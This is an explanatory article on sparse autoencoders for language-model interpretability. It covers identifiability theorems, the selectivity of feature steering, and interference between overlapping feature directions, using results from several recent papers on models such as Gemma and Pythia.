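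Larger SAEs find more concepts, but they also combine concepts that smaller SAEs keep apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can learn a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each, the sparsity penalty is 2 with separate features but √2 (about 1.41) with a combined one. The penalty therefore favours the nine entangled features, none of which changes the colour of every shape.

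Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It expressed each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304 more basic features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people, Germany and others. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so many features are not simply sums of these parts.

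They conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose and recommend trying several. They tested only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Learning from differences between texts

Pairs of images can identify factors that single images cannot, and Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply the same idea to text. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The adjective, the colour and the texture change, but the shape and the object do not. If the activations z are a linear function of the concepts c, so that z = Ac, the difference between the two texts is

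z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

Everything the two texts share cancels out. A *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) learns from these differences, so it has to represent only the concepts that vary within pairs. These concepts may be fewer than the dimensions, even if the network represents far more concepts altogether. The SSAE minimises reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero values in its code, in practice by limiting the sum of their absolute values.

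The theorem guarantees recovery up to order and scale under these assumptions:

- The activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent.
- For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged together change all the others.
- The concepts change by continuously varying amounts, in enough different combinations.

Each pair can change several concepts at once. Suppose colour, texture and shape vary, and each pair changes two of them. The correct code then has two nonzero numbers for every pair. A code that stores shape and the sum and difference of colour and texture has two nonzero numbers when colour and texture change, but three when shape changes with either of them. If all three kinds of pair are equally common, this code averages 2.67 nonzero numbers, which exceeds the limit. If colour and texture always changed together, the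 two codes would be equally sparse and the theorem would not apply.

The researchers tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) with those of Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for the same model, and a linear probe trained on labeled data.

| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
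| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The large advantage for correlated concepts fits the theory, which does not require concepts to be independent. On the four real-text datasets, the SSAE led Gemma Scope by 0.01 to 0.08, and the probe did better than both on all four. These codes were as long as the list of activations, so chance matches may have raised the scores.

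The experiments also give mixed evidence on whether identifiability makes a direction more useful. Directions with a higher MCC generally matched the real difference between two texts more closely. But when Joshi and colleagues made the code longer than the number of varying concepts, the MCC fell substantially while the directions became more accurate. They do not claim the method is always better than an ordinary SAE.

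Word order is another possible source of information. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model each concept as a linear function of concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token, and noise. They prove that the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale if these connections are sparse and the influence of earlier concepts varies enough. Their method uses an invertible linear map between concepts and activations, which cannot exist when there are more concepts than dimensions, so the guarantee does not cover superposition.

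### When a dictionary determines its codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) pursue a more modest goal, statistical identifiability, meaning that two training runs should give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign, whether or not the features are true concepts.

Even with an agreed dictionary, the same activations can have more than one code. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each code may use two of them. The activations (2, 1) can be written as twice the first direction plus the second, or as the first plus 1.41 times the third. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries have this ambiguity for any encoder.

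A classical condition from signal processing, the *restricted isometry property*, excludes it. For a dictionary D and some δ below 1, it requires

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code h. If two codes h and h′ gave the same activations, D(h − h′) would be zero, and the left inequality would then force h and h′ to be equal. Checking all combinations of features is impossible in practice, because there are far too many. Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that occur when two real inputs activate their features.

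Their theorem also requires a low reconstruction error and enough variety in the codes. For each feature, some pairs of inputs must share that feature and no other, much like the condition in the theorem on image pairs, and no two features may always occur together. Any two SAEs that meet these conditions are nearly the same, and the difference between them shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

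The researchers modified a TopK SAE by allowing negative numbers in the code, adding a penalty for violating the isometry condition, and replacing the encoder with a five-step one. The superposition example shows why a better encoder may be necessary. There, no encoder of the form ReLU(Wx + b) can give A the value 1 whenever A is present, alone or with one other concept, and 0 when only B or only C is present.

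In the next table, the first number in each cell is the average cosine similarity of matched features in two runs. The second is the share of features active in either run that are active in both. The changes are cumulative.

| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.52 |
| Negative numbers allowed | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.52 |
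| Isometry penalty | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.36 |

The full method was almost perfectly stable on artificial data but less stable than the ordinary TopK SAE on both real networks. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower stability to the training process, because the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error. But that error was about 150 times as large on Pythia as on the artificial data, so the theorem may guarantee little on Pythia.

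Greater stability also did not clearly improve the features. On Pythia, all four versions detected known concepts from a few features with similar accuracy (0.906 to 0.909). In a test of removing an unwanted concept, such as gender from a classifier of professions, the unstable TopK SAE scored highest at 0.38, compared with 0.33 for the version whose codes agreed best between runs.

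## Whether changing one direction changes one thing

To *steer* a language model, a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, or sets the feature to a chosen value, and lets the rest of the network run. Ideally, this is an *isolated intervention*, which changes the target concept and no others. Checking this directly requires measuring many concepts after each change, so researchers often rely on evidence that is easier to collect. They may show that a feature is active only when the text contains one concept, or that the effect of changing two features together equals the sum of their separate effects. Neither property guarantees that changing a feature will leave other concepts unchanged.

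### A small matrix of effects

Suppose feature A is active only in sentences about science, and feature B only in sentences with positive sentiment. We steer each feature and measure how the log-odds of both concepts change in the model's output, where a concept with probability p has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Science | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
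| Steer A | +3 | +2 |
| Steer B | +1 | +4 |
| Steer both | +4 | +6 |

Each feature responds to a single concept, and the bottom row is exactly the sum of the two rows above it. But steering A also makes the text more positive, and steering B also makes it more scientific. If each intervention changed only its own concept, both side effects would be zero.

One of these properties can hold without another because they concern different parts of the network. The layers before a feature determine what activates it, and the layers after it determine what it changes. Additivity requires only that the later layers behave roughly linearly. In this example, they might compute 3a + b for science and 2a + 4b for sentiment, where a and b are the strengths of the two features. The effects of A and B then add up exactly, even though each feature affects both concepts.

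### Four labelled concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured all three properties on the same features. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007. The researchers could also correlate two labels, such as science and positive sentiment, by repeating some sentences more often than others.

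They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations, including the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE). For comparison, they trained linear probes on the labels. The probes had the highest mean correlation coefficient (MCC) until the correlation between the two labels reached about 0.9. The SSAE and the TopK SAE generally did best among the unsupervised methods.

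The DCI scores were more encouraging. All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, so most features responded to one concept and a simple classifier could recover every concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features. Adding features to a probe usually helped little after about the first ten.

From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective, and that if it failed, it would be because a feature had too little effect on its own concept, not because it changed other concepts. To test this, they took the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They also added back the part of the activations that the SAE could not reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of steering. They then used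 a probe on the model's final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept changed.

They summarised the resulting matrix with two ratios. The *selectivity* of a feature compares entries in its row:

selectivity = |effect on its own concept| / Σ |effects on other concepts|

In the small matrix above, A has a selectivity of 3/2 = 1.5 and B has a selectivity of 4/1 = 4. The other ratio, *independence*, is calculated the same way for a column and measures how much a concept depends on its own feature alone. Science has an independence of 3/1 = 3 and sentiment has an independence of 4/2 = 2. Neither ratio has an upper limit, because the denominator leaves out the intended effect. A ratio of 1 means the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect.

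The next table gives the average for each kind of SAE, with the highest single value in brackets. The correlation is between the two correlated labels in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
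| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every average is below 1, so a typical feature's side effects added up to more than its intended effect. Mueller and colleagues take the high maxima as a sign that the SAEs recovered at least one concept selectively. But even at the best selectivity, 1.29, the side effects totalled 78 per cent of the intended effect.

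The ratios look worse partly because the denominator has many terms. The four concepts have eleven values between them, and a feature for one domain can have side effects on the seven values of the other three concepts. If its selectivity is 0.5, its average effect on those seven values is about 29 per cent of its effect on the target, which is still far from an isolated intervention.

### Effects that add up

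Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once, one for the concept being measured and one for an unrelated concept. They compared the change in log-odds with the sum of the changes from steering each feature separately, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE, model and level of correlation. The researchers call this property *disjointness*.

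For the ReLU and TopK SAEs, which they trained on a middle layer, the finding that effects sum tells us something about the later layers. For the SSAE, this result is almost guaranteed, because they trained it on the final layer, where a linear probe measures the log-odds, so the effects of any two directions added there must sum. R² is also a lenient measure when the strengths vary fifty-fold, because large differences in the main effects can hide small interactions.

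Additivity is still useful because someone who has measured the effects of single features can predict the effects of combinations. They might also cancel a side effect by steering a second feature in the opposite direction. In the small matrix, steering A at full strength and B at minus half strength changes science by 2.5 and sentiment by 0. Cancelling side effects this way requires first measuring the features' effects on every concept that matters.

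The choice of features is unlikely to explain the poor selectivity. Earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated influence on the final probe. The effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. The probes are also an unlikely cause, since each performed at chance on the other concepts in ordinary sentences. However, setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may produce activations unlike those of any ordinary sentence, and the probes' accuracy on such activations is unknown.

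The study covers only four concepts in sentences generated from a grammar, and it steered one feature at a time although each concept was spread over about ten features. Steering the whole group at once might be more selective. Its clearest result is that high disentanglement scores did not predict that steering a feature would change only one concept, even in a simple setting with perfect labels.

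### When directions overlap

Side effects can also arise because the directions of two features overlap. Take two features with directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1 and an inner product of 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Suppose that later layers read each feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. Raising the first feature by 2 adds 2f₁ to the activations. The reading for the first feature rises by 2, and the reading for the second rises by

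2 × 0.3 = 0.6

although nobody meant to change it. Researchers call this *interference*. It is perfectly additive. If someone also raises the second feature by 1, the two readings rise by 2.3 and 1.6, exactly the sums of the separate effects.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried to reduce interference by making the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) almost orthogonal. They motivate this with the independent causal mechanisms principle. They treat each feature as a mechanism and want changing one feature to leave the effects of the others unchanged. But the principle does not require directions in activation space to be orthogonal, so connecting it to orthogonality requires a separate argument.

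Their argument is a theorem about a simplified model. Let Z be a list of d feature strengths and D a matrix whose columns are the d feature directions, each of length 1. The activations are DZ. Projecting them onto the directions gives the readings GZ, where G = DᵀD is the table of inner products between directions. If the directions were orthogonal, G would be the identity matrix I and the readings would equal the true strengths. A matrix A turns strengths into output scores, so the ideal output depends on AZ and the actual output on AGZ.

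Now raise one feature by δ. The theorem bounds the expected squared distance between the ideal and the actual output probabilities, averaged over the choice of feature:

average mismatch ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ² (d − 1) μ

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and μ is the average squared inner product between different features. The first term is the interference present before the intervention, and the second comes from the intervention. With the two features above, δ²(d − 1)μ is 4 × 1 × 0.09 = 0.36, the square of the 0.6 that spilled over.

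### How orthogonal 65,536 features can be

Miller and colleagues used an SAE with d = 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have only m = 2,304 dimensions, so the features cannot all be orthogonal. The *Welch bound*, a result from signal processing, gives the minimum overlap. After leaving out each feature's inner product with itself, it becomes

μ ≥ (d − m) / (m (d − 1))

Here the right side is about 0.00042, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0205, which corresponds to an angle of about 88.8 degrees. Randomly chosen directions have a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.0208. A penalty on overlap can therefore get only slightly below the random value, but it can help if training has made the features overlap much more than random directions do.

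Overlaps of 0.02 can add up to a large effect because each feature overlaps with 65,535 others. The factor (d − 1)μ in the theorem is the sum of the squared overlaps for an average feature, and by the Welch bound it is at least 27.4. If such a feature is raised by 2, the squared changes in all the other readings add up to at least about 110, compared with 4 for the intended change.

This makes the theorem very loose at realistic sizes. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2, and the second term of the bound exceeds 2 once ‖A‖δ exceeds about 0.38. Miller and colleagues set the inserted feature to 200 in their main experiment, so the theorem could restrict the mismatch only if ‖A‖ were below 0.002. They acknowledge that the bound is not tight even in a toy example with 12 features in 8 dimensions, although the mismatch there fell as the overlap fell.

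The theorem gives such a large total spill partly because it includes the reading of every feature, however small. The SAE allows only 20 active features per token. If only those mattered, the minimum overlap would give a total spill of about 0.18 for a change of 2. The theorem is therefore a reason to try reducing overlap, but only an experiment can show whether that helps.

### Swapping names in arithmetic problems

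Miller and colleagues trained the SAE to minimise

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ ⟨f_j, f_k⟩²

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the sum runs over pairs of different features. Computing all pairs at every step would be too expensive, so they drew 1,024 random features each time. They compared penalties of λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

They then inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma's 26, so that all information had to pass through it. With the feature directions fixed, they trained small additions to the model's weights on worked solutions to math problems. The experiment therefore tests a model that has adapted to nearly orthogonal features, whereas Mueller and colleagues left their models unchanged. The penalty reduced the overlap as intended and did not significantly change accuracy on a standard set of school arithmetic problems.

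For the main test, the researchers found 12 features that each represented a male first name and chose 30 problems about a male character. In each problem, they turned off the feature for the character's name wherever it appeared and turned on the feature for another name. With 12 original names, 11 replacements for each name and 30 problems, there were 3,960 cases. If the intervention changed only the name, the solution should use the new name and the arithmetic should stay the same.

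The new name appeared in about 74.9 per cent of solutions with the strictest penalty and 62.2 per cent without one, and the share rose steadily with the penalty. The old name almost always disappeared. Arithmetic accuracy stayed between 60 and 66 per cent across all the settings tried. In another example, the researchers replaced "Mike" with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still found the right answer, 624 pages of letters a year.

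Two other metrics measure side effects more directly. One is the share of the original solution's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap. The other is a divergence that measures how much the mix of active features changes, where 0 means no change.

| Penalty λ | Tokens preserved (higher is better) | Change in active features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
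| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty did best on both measures, but by small margins, and its confidence interval for preserved tokens slightly overlaps the interval for no penalty. The two middle penalties did worse than no penalty, even though they reduced the overlap between features. If this overlap were the main cause of side effects, each reduction should have helped. Miller and colleagues say they cannot draw a definite conclusion from the middle results.

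Results for other concepts were also mixed. When the researchers swapped animals, arithmetic accuracy was 72.5 per cent with the strictest penalty and 62.8 per cent without one. The new animal appeared about equally often (93.4 and 90.6 per cent). When they swapped locations, the mix of active features changed less with the strictest penalty, but the share of preserved tokens was about the same. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often.

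The SAE trained with the strictest penalty also used only about two thirds as many features as the one trained without a penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using fewer features, with some concepts no longer represented separately.

Miller and colleagues point out the more basic limit that the name does not affect the answer. Mike and Paul write the same number of pages, so a correct answer after the swap shows only that the intervention did not disrupt the calculation. A harder test would change a quantity. If Mike writes to two friends three times a week instead of twice, with three pages per letter, the answer should change from 624 to 936 while the rest of the solution keeps its form. Passing this test would show that changing a feature has the intended effects with few unintended ones.

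### Whether orthogonality is the right target

Mueller and colleagues warn that making features orthogonal may not recover independent mechanisms, while Miller and colleagues find that orthogonality helps. These results are compatible because the two groups tested different things.

The warning is based on the finding that features with additive effects still had side effects. But features can have additive effects without having orthogonal directions, as the example with an inner product of 0.3 shows. Mueller and colleagues did not vary the overlap between features, so we can't tell from their experiment whether less overlap would have reduced the side effects.

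A better argument for their warning is that later layers can use one feature for several purposes, even when orthogonality prevents it from being mistaken for another. In the small matrix at the start of this section, the strengths a and b could lie along orthogonal directions, and changing a would still change sentiment because the later layers use a to compute it. The theorem of Miller and colleagues does not exclude this. It compares the actual output with the ideal output AZ, so if A connects one feature to several concepts, changes to all of them count as intended.

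Independent evidence suggests that overlap matters more in some models than in others. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four language models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. In GPT-2-small, the best single predictor of this count was how close a feature's direction was to its nearest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the strength of the direction's direct effect on the model's output scores was a better predictor than this closeness.

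Duan also used the geometry of the features to pick those predicted to have few side effects. In GPT-2-small, these features disturbed about 13 per cent fewer later features per unit of effect than the ones predicted to be worst. In Gemma-2-2B, the model that Miller and colleagues used, the same procedure made no significant difference. The two models also had different SAEs, so either the models or the SAEs could explain the different results.

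Overlap may also be an incomplete measure of interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply three quantities for each pair of features:

effective interference = overlap × how often both are active × average product of their strengths when both are active

Suppose one pair has an overlap of 0.3 but is active together on 1 per cent of tokens, and another has an overlap of 0.05 but is active together on half of them. If the average product of strengths is 4 for both, their effective interference is 0.012 and 0.1, so the pair with the smaller overlap interferes about eight times as much. A penalty that treats all pairs alike, such as the one Miller and colleagues used, therefore puts much of its weight on pairs that are rarely active together.

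However, steering can change which features are active together. Inserting "aqua" into a problem about letters, for example, activates it alongside features it normally never appears with. Effective interference describes ordinary text, so it may underestimate the side effects of an unusual intervention. Costa and Tolooshams also stress that effective interference measures how features combine in the SAE's reconstruction, and does not by itself indicate harm to the model's behaviour.

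### What each experiment licenses

In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's *causal ladder* to decide which conclusions an experiment supports. The ladder has three rungs:

- *Association*: does A correlate with B?
- *Intervention*: does changing A change B?
- *Counterfactual*: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence from one rung of the ladder of causation does not establish a claim on a higher one. For example, if a probe can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, the activations contain information about refusal, but testing whether they influence refusal requires changing them. Even then, an average effect over many prompts does not show what would have made the model refuse one particular prompt.

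| Evidence | Rung | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC and DCI scores of Mueller and colleagues | association | simple classifiers can read the concepts from the features | what happens when someone changes a feature |
| Their steering tests | intervention | on these sentences and at these strengths, single features change several concepts | whether other features or groups of features would be more selective |
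| Name swaps of Miller and colleagues | intervention | in the adapted model, the strictest penalty makes the new name appear more often | whether other concepts stay fixed, and whether the result holds for features that affect the answer |

A single swap comes close to the top rung, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one change and see how that change affects the output. The swap may still not show what the model would have written if the problem had been about somebody else, since the inserted activations may differ from those the other name normally produces. Miller and colleagues could easily check this by comparing the solution after a swap from Mike to Paul with the solution to the same problem written about Paul, because their problems are templates with a gap for the name. Their measure of preserved tokens instead uses the original solution about Mike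 for comparison.

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish a *control handle* from an internal variable. If adding a direction reliably makes a model more polite, the direction is a handle on politeness. A researcher needs more evidence to claim that the model itself represents politeness along this direction and uses it to compute its output. For example, the researcher could show that the direction works on new kinds of text, affects little else, and combines predictably with other interventions. The SAE features that Mueller and colleagues tested combined predictably but had considerable side effects.

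Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals to see how often papers claim too much. Readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. This result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and the researchers describe their work as a pilot study of potential gaps between wording and evidence. Miller and colleagues, for example, conclude that they exchanged one concept without affecting others, but they measured only a few possible side effects, and the new name was missing from a quarter of the solutions even at the best setting.

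### Judging methods by usefulness alone

Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Under this more pragmatic standard, it would not matter whether a feature is the model's true variable for a concept. Supporters can point out that internal measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity have been poor guides to what a method has found.

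The experiments of Mueller and colleagues support part of this argument. They expected selective steering based on their disentanglement scores, and found the side effects only when they measured what steering changed. The SSAE had an average selectivity of only 0.29 to 0.50, despite the theoretical guarantee of its identifiability theorem.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is useful elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. Whether it rules them out is a question of identifiability. They cite methods that worked in testing and then failed: edits to a model's knowledge that disappeared when someone rephrased the question, and probes that lost accuracy on new kinds of data. In their view, a theory of identifiability lets researchers predict such failures because it shows which assumption to check.

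How much this reply matters depends on the use. Someone swapping names in arithmetic problems can choose the strictest penalty because it worked best on 3,960 such cases, without knowing why. But suppressing a dangerous behaviour in untested situations requires a reason to expect the same result there. Identifiability can provide that reason only if its assumptions also hold in those situations, which researchers can rarely check for a large language model.

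Joshi and colleagues also accept that different tasks need different guarantees. Editing a single fact may require recovering each variable separately, whereas steering may require only recovering the group of dimensions that carries a concept. That weaker requirement suits the SAEs of Mueller and colleagues, in which each concept occupied about ten features. To test whether it is enough, researchers would have to steer whole groups and measure the effects on all the other concepts.
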